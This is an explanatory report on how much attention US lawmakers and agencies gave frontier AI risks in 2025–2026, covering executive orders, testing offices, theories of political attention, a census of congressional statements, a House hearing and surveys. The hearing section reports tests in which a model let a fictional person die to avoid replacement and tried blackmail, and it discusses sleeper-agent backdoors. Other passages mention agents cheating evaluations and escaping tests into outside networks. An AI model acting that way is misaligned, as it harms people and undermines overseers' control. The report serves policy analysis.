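# Attention to frontier AI risks among US policymakers, and the small community that follows them in Washington

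## What policymaker attention is, and who in Washington deals with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. A model is a trained program, and a general-purpose one can draft a contract, debug software and answer questions about chemistry. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. US policymakers (members of Congress and their staff, the White House, and senior agency officials) decide whether the federal government tests these models, restricts them, buys them or leaves them alone. They rely on a small number of specialists whose main work is to follow frontier AI and its risks for policy purposes. Attention is the time and notice that policymakers give to the subject. Any statement about it needs a date, because attention was thin in January 2026 and had surged by September.

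### The terms

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which introduced a narrower legal term alongside the everyday one. The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* gives automated hacking as an example of such a capability. The definition does not consider biological capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at designing toxins but poor at breaking into networks.

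Frontier capability risks are the serious harms that frontier models could cause or enable. There are three main kinds, of which cyberattack is the best documented. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker and therefore unpatched) across major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Defenders can use such findings to repair software, and attackers can use them to break in.

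The usual example for biological and chemical weapons is a hypothetical model that helps a person with modest training redesign a toxin or get past the laboratory steps where an amateur would fail. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it, in ways they cannot readily stop. A small-scale case would be an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer on its own) that breaks out of a test and into an outside company's network. Six technology companies promised the White House in September 2026 to adopt controls against this sort of unintended access, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

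Two more terms describe where the technology may be heading. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so two officials who disagree about whether AGI is near may just be using the term differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new phrase has, for now, the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, which only Congress can change. A federal notice about "SI" may therefore concern a chatbot that helps people renew a passport. A count of the phrase in agency papers would show a huge rise after September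 2026, but the rise would not measure interest in superintelligence.

### Who decides, and what each can order

General federal rules for AI developers have to come from Congress, as NPR noted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Committees do most of the work. They hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and draft and amend bills. A committee can make a chief executive testify, but making the company delay a model takes a statute, which must pass both chambers and then either be signed by the president or win a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The staff of a member's personal office can write bills, letters and questions, but they can't order anyone outside the office to do anything. For background, they can read papers by Congress's in-house researchers, such as the Congressional Research Service's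 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published five weeks after Trump signed the June order. Congress closed its dedicated technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

The president can direct agencies by executive order, but he can use one to impose duties on private companies only if the Constitution or a statute already gives him the power. Trump did not try to impose such duties in his June order. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Developers can choose whether to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

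The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, sets the threshold for "covered." Its director makes the designation after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the whole scheme. The order gives NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, only a consulting role, although Tom's Hardware lists it as one of the builders of the benchmark. None of these bodies can use the order to stop a release. Because the benchmark is classified, congressional staff without a clearance cannot check where the threshold falls.

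The civilian office that tests frontier models is part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". By late November 2026, NIST had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page for the center. Most of the record still uses the name CAISI.

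The office cannot issue orders, so companies submit models to it under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined more recently, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting notice from December 2025, lists the office's work as measuring how well models find and exploit software flaws, how well they predict and design biological molecules, and how easily an outsider can trick them into misbehaving. Under the office's current mission statement, staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. Loss of control is not among the examples, though the office has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

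The Commerce Department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. These legally require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The bureau can refuse a licence, and a company that ships anyway risks fines and prosecution. Since 2022 the bureau has applied these controls to advanced AI chips bound for China. It cannot require a company to test a model before offering it to customers in the United States.

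A newer body, the "Super Intelligence Force", spans several agencies. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Crowell & Moring list its leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. By mid-October they had also told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Any legal force behind that demand has to come from the offices the members already hold, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to investigate companies. On 5 November the Justice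 Department set up its own task force to pursue criminals and foreign states that tamper with American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

The government probably has more leverage over AI developers than its formal powers suggest. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Under the June order, officials also help developers choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a covered model, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use such arrangements against companies it is in conflict with. A developer with federal contracts may feel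 less free to decline them.

### Mentioning, prioritising, understanding, acting

People who write about Washington and AI often treat four different things as one, though each leaves different evidence. A senator may mention a risk in a speech. A committee may put it on its agenda, giving it scarce time ahead of other business. The senator or her staff may understand it, meaning they have roughly correct beliefs about what the models can do and what the evidence for that is. Congress or an agency may act on it by changing what people or companies are required to do or what the government pays for.

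| | What an observer would see | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The issue in speeches, press releases, posts and remarks at hearings | Words cost little, and an order or a fashion can change them overnight |
| Agenda | A hearing on the issue itself, a date for a committee vote, a staff member assigned to it, a deadline for an agency | A full agenda can end in nothing |
| Understanding | Correct answers to factual questions, follow-up questions that depend on technical detail, bills whose definitions fit real models | A lobbyist or an aide may have written the clever question |
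| Action | A statute, an appropriation, a binding rule, a refused licence, a cancelled contract | A voluntary pledge can look like a rule |

These do not have to happen in order. Congress can act on something that few of its members understand, and a well-informed staffer can spend years on a subject that never gets a hearing. Issues that reach the agenda often lead to no action, and there is a body of research on why. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands, urgent requests and outside shocks among the barriers that keep issues off the agenda, then examines why governments never adopt some policies that reach it.

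The same document can belong in two rows. The June order was action for federal agencies, because it gave them 30 or 60 days to do particular things, but it was an invitation to AI developers. The September accord is harder to place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the six signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the year and "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord more than talk, but it is still less than a rule because there is no penalty for missing them.

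### Three accounts of political attention

Political scientists had spent decades studying how governments notice problems before people in Washington began to worry about language models. Three of their accounts can be used to predict how much attention governments will give a technical risk that few people follow.

The oldest account is by the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is of crucial importance. A problem "suddenly leaps into prominence", stays there briefly, and fades while still largely unsolved. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed but the public is not. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also euphorically confident that society can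 solve the problem quickly. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the last, the issue drifts into what Downs called a "twilight realm", where the programmes and offices that governments created at the peak of attention usually survive.

If attention to frontier AI follows Downs's cycle, only a small group will worry for a long period, then attention will jump after a frightening event, confident proposals will follow, and interest will decline, more because of cost and boredom than because of any solution. Attention that climbed steadily without a triggering event, or stayed high for years, would count against the cycle. The account fits AI badly in one respect. Downs thought that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, as with poverty or racism in the 1960s, but AI models keep improving,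 so interest could fade while the hazard is still growing. *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"* (Gupta and Jenkins-Smith, 2015) notes that he also drew his examples from domestic policy, above all the environment. Critics have added that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about officials more than the public. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in the federal government: problems that people recognise, policy proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. Occasionally the three come together in a "window of opportunity", making major change possible. He borrowed the idea of separate streams from earlier work on organisations as "garbage cans". According to a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage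 Can As a Model of Policy Making*, people devise solutions because it helps them keep a job or expand a unit, not in response to any particular problem, so the solutions exist before anybody needs them.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close before anyone uses them, and that attention may shift to a different problem before anyone has solved the first. For a technical risk with few followers, Kingdon's theory predicts that Congress will turn to existing proposals when a window opens, and a small community will have drafted only a few. Either the window will close with nothing passed, or one group's ready-made text will pass whether or not it fits the event that opened the window. If alarmed lawmakers instead wrote sound measures from scratch, that would count against Kingdon.

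Kingdon's original theory mainly concerned how issues and proposals come up for serious consideration. Later scholars extended the framework to the stages after agenda-setting (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, *Alive and Kicking at 40*). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the framework as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can reasonably think about the same problem in more than one way. That description suits frontier AI, which officials can see as a security threat, an industry to protect or a race with China.

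Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that policymakers in Washington get plenty of warnings, and that the hard part is sorting through them. Advocates, agencies, academics and companies all send them information on many topics at once. Policymakers have to rank this information for action and give some problems attention over others, a process the book calls agenda-setting. Because human attention is limited, they do this disproportionately, ignoring most signals and giving a few far too much weight.

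An established group of agencies, committees and interests handles an issue and shares a view of what matters. Its members filter out information that doesn't fit that view, as officials once ignored environmental harm from pesticides because the accepted goal was to grow more food. Policy changes little while evidence accumulates outside the group. Eventually something gets through, attention shifts, and policy changes abruptly to make up for lost time, sometimes going too far. Baumgartner and Jones had described the same alternation between calm, incremental change and abrupt change in their earlier work.

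If officials weighed many independent signals in proportion to their importance, the errors would roughly cancel, and the distribution of year-to-year policy changes would look like a bell curve. When they fixate on a few signals and neglect the rest, the distribution has fat tails, with many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more enormous ones than in a bell curve.

Jones and Baumgartner's account predicts that policymakers will under-react to frontier AI for as long as they keep their existing view of it, then respond out of proportion to whatever triggered the change. Policy that moved in step with test results, with a bit more oversight for each more capable model, would count against the account. If information is plentiful and policymakers' capacity to absorb it is the bottleneck, more briefings from more experts may change little, and the shortage would be of congressional staff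 with time to read them. But much of what matters about frontier models is known only inside the companies or is classified by the NSA, so the claim that information is abundant may be weaker here than it was for pesticides.

All three accounts are compatible with a long quiet followed by a surge, so the surge of 2026 doesn't show which is right, though its aftermath might. Downs would expect interest to fade with the problem unsolved and a few new offices left behind. On Kingdon's view, the result depends on whose proposal was ready when the policy window opened. Jones and Baumgartner allow for a larger and more lasting result, a sudden shift to a new settlement that then resists change as strongly as the old one did.

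## What lawmakers have said: counts of statements, hearings and bills

Testing any of these accounts requires a measure of attention from before the surge of September 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI* (16 January 2026) is the closest thing to a census, summarising what every sitting member of Congress had said publicly about AI. It was written by zroe1, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. By this count, roughly 20 of the 535 members (about 4%) took the prospect of AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members (about 28%).

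### A census by language model

Two language models did most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, searched the web for each member's statements on AI and compiled notes and quotations. GPT-4o, an older model made by OpenAI, then gave each member three scores:

- **AGI.** How "AGI-pilled" the member is, which is slang for believing that AGI is a serious prospect.
- **Existential risk.** How much the member's statements reflect a fear that AI could destroy humanity. The instructions reserved the top of the scale for politicians who see a risk to humanity and not only to the United States.
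- **China.** A member scores 0 for leaving China out of the subject, 50 for citing it as one motive among several, and 100 for citing it as the only motive and treating an AI race as a serious concern.

The author then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. Running all of the code cost about $300.

zroe1 calculated each score as an average of GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If GPT-4o would answer 90 with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.4, the recorded score would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. This is steadier than a single answer, but it gives a score near the middle both to members with middling views and to members whose statements the model could read either way.

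*What Washington Says About AGI* found no obvious party split in its AGI scores. It found both parties "fixated" on China, with the most conservative members more likely than the most progressive to talk about nothing else. The existential risk scores looked mostly like noise, although most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Moderates also seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either end of the political spectrum. The author thought this pattern was probably real but too weak to prove. One reader argued that because Congress has few moderates and few members who worry about existential risk, a chart would show hardly any worried moderates even if ideology made no difference.

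The list of "roughly 20" has 21 names on it, each with a short label. Sorted by label, they look like this:

| Label | Members | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety | Sanders, Blumenthal, Foster, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Krishnamoorthi, Hawley | 1 | 7 |
| Concerned about safety, with a qualification such as "somewhat" or "maybe" | Murphy, Beyer, Rounds, Crenshaw, Tokuda, Moran | 3 | 3 |
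| Not concerned about safety, or only about losing to China | Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Slotkin, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts | 6 | 1 |

The whole list is almost evenly split between the parties, but a third of it (seven members) belongs in the bottom row. Five of those seven are labeled as caring only about losing a race to China. The other two are Elissa Slotkin, labeled "mostly" concerned about China, and Bruce Westerman, labeled "not necessarily" concerned about safety. That leaves 14 members, or 2.6% of Congress, whose public statements showed some concern about safety, and ten of them are Democrats or Bernie Sanders. Only eight members, or 1.5%, have the safety label without a qualification. The 4% figure therefore measures belief that AGI is coming and overstates how many members had publicly worried about what AGI might do.

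### How much weight the scores can bear

Some of the quotes on the list have little to do with AGI. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". He could have said the same about AI that reads X-rays and never improves. By contrast, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, was worried about how a capable system might behave. He said he had grown much more worried over the past five years because AI algorithms evolve somewhat as living things do, and many of the strategies that living things evolve are deceptive.

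Other entries also provide little evidence. Josh Hawley's quote is about "the transhumanist revolution". Dan Crenshaw's entry has no quote, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. But GPT-4o scored each member on a whole file of statements, so a weak sample quote doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

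The list also omits at least two members who spoke about advanced AI at a House hearing in June 2025. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about an AI model that had tried blackmail in an experiment. It is hard to see why Burlison would rank above them. zroe1 checked the quotes for the listed members and found very few inventions and at least one minor mistake, but that check could not reveal quotes that Claude had missed.

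The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy but maintains that they contain "much more signal than noise", and describes much of the code as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it with little human review. Some spot checks of the scores looked reasonable. The scores were not compared with scores from human readers, which is the usual test for this kind of work. The author encouraged a reader to try to replicate the results.

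Even perfectly accurate scores would measure only what members say in public. The 151 without substantial quotes may include people who follow AI closely, because members can't repeat what they hear in classified briefings, and others may be waiting for their party to take a position. Public statements can also overstate a member's commitment. A reader who had recently begun working in policy warned that some of the politicians who speak best about an issue are the most beholden to special interests, and that a member can profess concern and then find a flaw in every bill that addresses it. Surveys of officials avoid part of this problem by asking them directly.

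One of the study's conclusions, "Those who know the technology fear it", is weaker than the rest. zroe1 notes that three of the members strongest on AI safety have technical training: Foster, Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Don Beyer, who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. But zroe1 chose these examples from members who worry about AI. Showing that knowledge causes fear would also require counting the technically trained members who don't worry.

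The study supports only a rough estimate that, by January 2026, a few per cent of members of Congress had publicly spoken of AGI as a real prospect. The true share could be half or double that.

### Witnesses, laws and the trouble with counting "AI"

Official and academic counts use better records, but they measure attention to AI in general, not just to frontier risks. The best known are in an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* analyzed how often AI came up in legislative discussions. The *AI Index Report 2026* measures attention in Congress by the number of witnesses at hearings related to AI, which was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

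Stanford's headline finding is a twentyfold rise in the witness count since 2017. The count jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous, but in 2025 it was 22% lower than in 2023. By this measure, congressional attention to AI wasn't climbing steadily in the years before the 2026 surge. Nor did it track the capabilities of AI models, which improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

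The mix of witnesses also changed between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, and that of a catch-all category that includes nonprofit organisations rose from 26% to 38%. Government's share fell from 35% to 10%, and academia's fell from 26% to 15%.

None of these counts separates out frontier capability risks. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas. The largest are general AI governance, with 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025, and national security and defence, with 74. The others include finance, education, health, energy and transport. No category covers catastrophic risk or loss of control, so a witness who warned about an AI system escaping its operators would be counted under governance or national security, along with people discussing government chatbots or drones.

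Much of lawmakers' attention to AI went to problems other than frontier risks. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, a legal briefing, describes hearings in both chambers on the harm that chatbots might do to children, and a Senate-passed bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. These are real harms with identifiable victims, and efforts to address them drew support from both parties. A count of "AI hearings" combines the hearings on chatbots and children with those on frontier models.

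Automated counts can be even less accurate. An online tracker called *Hearings* includes any congressional meeting with AI in its title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 its list of upcoming AI hearings included "Court Packing: A Threat to the Supreme Court's Legitimacy", because the subcommittee holding it has AI in its name, along with courts and intellectual property.

Counts of bills and laws have the same problem. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, sorts federal AI bills into five categories by intent. Any such list counts each bill once, regardless of how many sponsors it has or how likely it is to pass. Enacted laws are a stricter test. Congress passed 25 laws related to AI from 2016 to 2025, more than any other legislature in the G20, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford's American example from 2025 is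 the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025. Stanford warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and that it counts a huge bill with many AI provisions as a single law.

Counts of AI activity in Congress run into the hundreds, while the one attempt to count members who talk about AGI found 21. The two figures use different units, so their ratio is meaningless. But the rise in hearings or bills does not prove that Congress was attending to frontier AI, because most of them were about other subjects.

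### One hearing: the House China committee, 25 June 2025

Reading a single hearing closely can separate what the totals combine. On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, held a hearing on AI. The transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). Sixteen members attended and 14 asked questions, with about five minutes each.

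Three witnesses testified. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy. Mark Beall, who had helped start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another to superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems no matter who built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

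Four of the 14 questioners took up loss of control or AI misbehaviour:

- **Raja Krishnamoorthi**, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. He then asked Clark about an Anthropic experiment in which a model called Alex could let a man named Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied that the company puts models into extreme test scenarios. Pressed on whether Alex had let Kyle die, he said "Correct".
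- **Neal Dunn** asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a model could act normally for six months and then change. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to find, and that testing one model for them would take a team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn answered.
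- **Jill Tokuda**, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had used up her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she asked for the answers in writing.
- **Nathaniel Moran**, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and write their own programming, sometimes in ways that people can't control. Clark said nobody should want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor.

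The other ten asked about chip smuggling, propaganda, state laws, energy, data centres, jobs, espionage and military planning. Some of their questions came close to the subject. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI, and Clark said it was too early to decide. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses. Beall had just started to discuss superintelligence in his reply when Moulton's time ran out.

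The focus on China shaped much of these exchanges. Dunn began with an American model that had misbehaved in an American laboratory. Clark responded by turning to Chinese models, where similar behaviour might go unreported, and Dunn's next question, the one about sleeper agents, concerned "the Chinese AI". Clark had already told the committee in his opening statement that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". Moran asked how the United States could use automated AI research while stopping China from getting the same capability, and then what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was the point at which a system can build its own successors, a line that would apply to any country.

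The frame also led speakers to discuss safety in terms of speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said what the committee had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He concluded that the country had to win and asked twice whether too much safety would slow it down. Clark compared safety research to airbags, which help sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" cost speed. Torres treated superintelligence as the prize in the race and didn't ask whether the winner could control it.

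Beall also adapted his message to his audience. He had prepared remarks telling members that the superintelligence race could not be won, "only survived", and that the United States might need a treaty. When he spoke, he used neither phrase and introduced his proposals as a way to secure American dominance.

The frame of competition with China can distort, but it also brought 16 members of both parties to a hearing where a witness talked about losing control of superintelligence. A hearing on loss of control alone might have drawn fewer of them, or might never have been scheduled.

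People who followed AI policy disagreed about how much the hearing meant. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer from the same week, described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi went through the session member by member and found that most of the talk was about beating China, with some excellent questions mixed in. The transcript fits the second description better, since only four of the 14 questioners raised the subject, and for three of them it was one topic among several.

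Three of those four also drew on material the witnesses had supplied. Dunn cited Clark's newsletter, Tokuda cited Beall's testimony, and Krishnamoorthi cited an Anthropic experiment and mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark. Their concern may still be sincere, but the hearing reflected what two specialists had told members as well as what the members had noticed on their own.

A hearing is a poor test of what a member understands, partly because each member has so little time to speak. thezvi wondered whether Krishnamoorthi understood that an agency could run the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own computers without sending data to China. A commenter replied that congressional staff had been asking sharp questions about this case, including whether the developer could have trained a hidden backdoor into the model, and that nobody should judge a member on five minutes of questioning.

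The talk also did not bind anyone to act. Transformer noted that in the same week Congress seemed ready to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July.

### Thirty-five signatures, 13 May 2026

Signing a letter commits a member a little more than making a remark, because the member endorses a specific request in writing alongside colleagues from the other party. On 13 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a group of House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signers when it broke the story, but the finished letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), has 35, or 8% of the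 House. They are 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats.

The signers were worried about the number of software flaws being found. More than 99% of the thousands that Anthropic had found with Mythos were still unpatched on 7 April, and software makers, volunteer maintainers and federal agencies had no system for receiving, checking and fixing so many at once. The members asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to plan such a system, to help trusted defenders get early access to models like Mythos, and to work out which findings were too dangerous to publish. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

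In the sixth of their seven requests, the members went beyond software flaws and asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in what frontier models can do in hacking, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in AI research itself. They specifically mentioned models that help develop their own successors, which Moran, one of the signers, had asked about the previous June. They also asked for timely briefings to Congress whenever new capabilities affected national security. The letter does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and China appears mainly as a likely thief of American models.

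The signatures also allow a rough test of the January list. Fourteen of its 21 names are House members, and five of them signed: Foster, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi and Moran. That is 36%, against 7% of the rest of the House (30 out of 421). zroe1 had credited all five with some concern about safety. None of the five House members marked as unconcerned about safety, or interested only in China, signed. Two or three signatures either way would change the percentages a lot, and members often sign because a colleague on the same committee asks them to. Still, the scores seem to have partly predicted who would act four months later.

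The other 30 signers were not on the list. The January search may have missed their interest, or they may have become interested after Mythos. Earlier statements by two House members help to choose between these explanations. In 2024, Politico reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said more lawmakers were openly doubting whether advanced models were so dangerous. Lieu, who is on the January list, was also unpersuaded. He said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to write legislation, and that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm".

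Both men signed the letter in May 2026. It proposes voluntary arrangements and a plan, so they didn't have to change their minds about licensing. But by then Lieu had the kind of answer he had asked for, a named model and a count of the flaws it had found. Both had been thinking about frontier AI for years, so for these two, at least, the new element was a specific harm.

Senators also wrote letters. On the same day as the House group, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials about security risks from advanced AI (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He praised the administration's handling of Mythos and tied the risks to competition with China. On 26 June the office of Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, published a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing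 its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Neither senator was on the January list, and a year earlier few people in Congress would have had reason to ask about CAISI's publication policy.

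## Surveys of officials, and experiments on what makes legislators respond

Officials who say nothing about AI in public may still answer a confidential survey, click on a link in an email or sit through a briefing. Pollsters, political scientists and campaigners have tried all three, though mostly on officials outside Congress. Their results bear on why so few policymakers attended to frontier risks before 2026. Some may never have come across the argument for taking these risks seriously, and others may have heard it and thought it weak. More briefings could win over the first group, but the second would need better evidence, and they may be right to reject the argument.

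### What staff and local officials answer

Senior staff are easier to poll than members of Congress. Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, and LSG, a public affairs firm, survey chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors several times a year. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023), these staff rated how likely Congress was to "pass legislation to address each of the following issues this year". Only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass legislation on AI regulation (16% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans), compared with 13% for marijuana banking, 20% for rail safety and 82% for reauthorizing the Federal Aviation Administration.

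Punchbowl News's June 2023 survey had 146 respondents. In a sample of that size, 13% is about 19 people, with a margin of error of five to six points, and about four people would account for the gap between the parties. Respondents were also making a forecast, so a staffer who worried constantly about AI and one who never thought about it could both have said that Congress was unlikely to regulate it that year.

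In another edition, most of the staff who responded wanted Congress to take the lead on AI regulation. The headline was *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, but lawmakers may not share their staff's views.

HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff, has also polled aides. According to BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, 57% wanted the federal government and the states to share responsibility for regulating AI. Aides in both parties worried about bias and about "black-box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. BriefGlance doesn't give a sample size or dates, so the figures deserve little weight.

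More than half of the aides in that poll used AI tools regularly. In *Can Congress Use AI*, Tews (2026) interviews the managing director of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains staff, about helping them use these tools well. But an aide can draft letters with a chatbot every day without considering what a much stronger model might do. General discontent among staff doesn't reveal much about AI either. The Congressional Management Foundation survey in Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* asked senior staff how satisfied they were with their chamber's capacity.

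Academics have surveyed officials outside Washington about AI in more depth. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, within about six months of ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also to bring some benefits. Many felt inadequately informed to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two waves.

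That admission is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring exposure, but it concerns decisions about AI in general. For a town council, those might include whether the police should buy facial recognition software. A county commissioner doesn't vote on export controls or decide how the Commerce Department tests models. Local officials also have fewer staff and hear from fewer lobbyists than congressional offices do, so they probably knew less about AI than people on Capitol Hill did at the time.

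State legislators are a step closer to Congress. Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used a survey of 129 of them in 44 states to study how AI policy becomes partisan. That is under 2% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators. If those who answered were the ones already interested in AI, we could learn little about the rest from their answers.

### An email to 7,300 state offices

An experiment can avoid this problem by recording how legislators' offices behave outside a survey. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran such an experiment with an AI think tank and reported it in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy.

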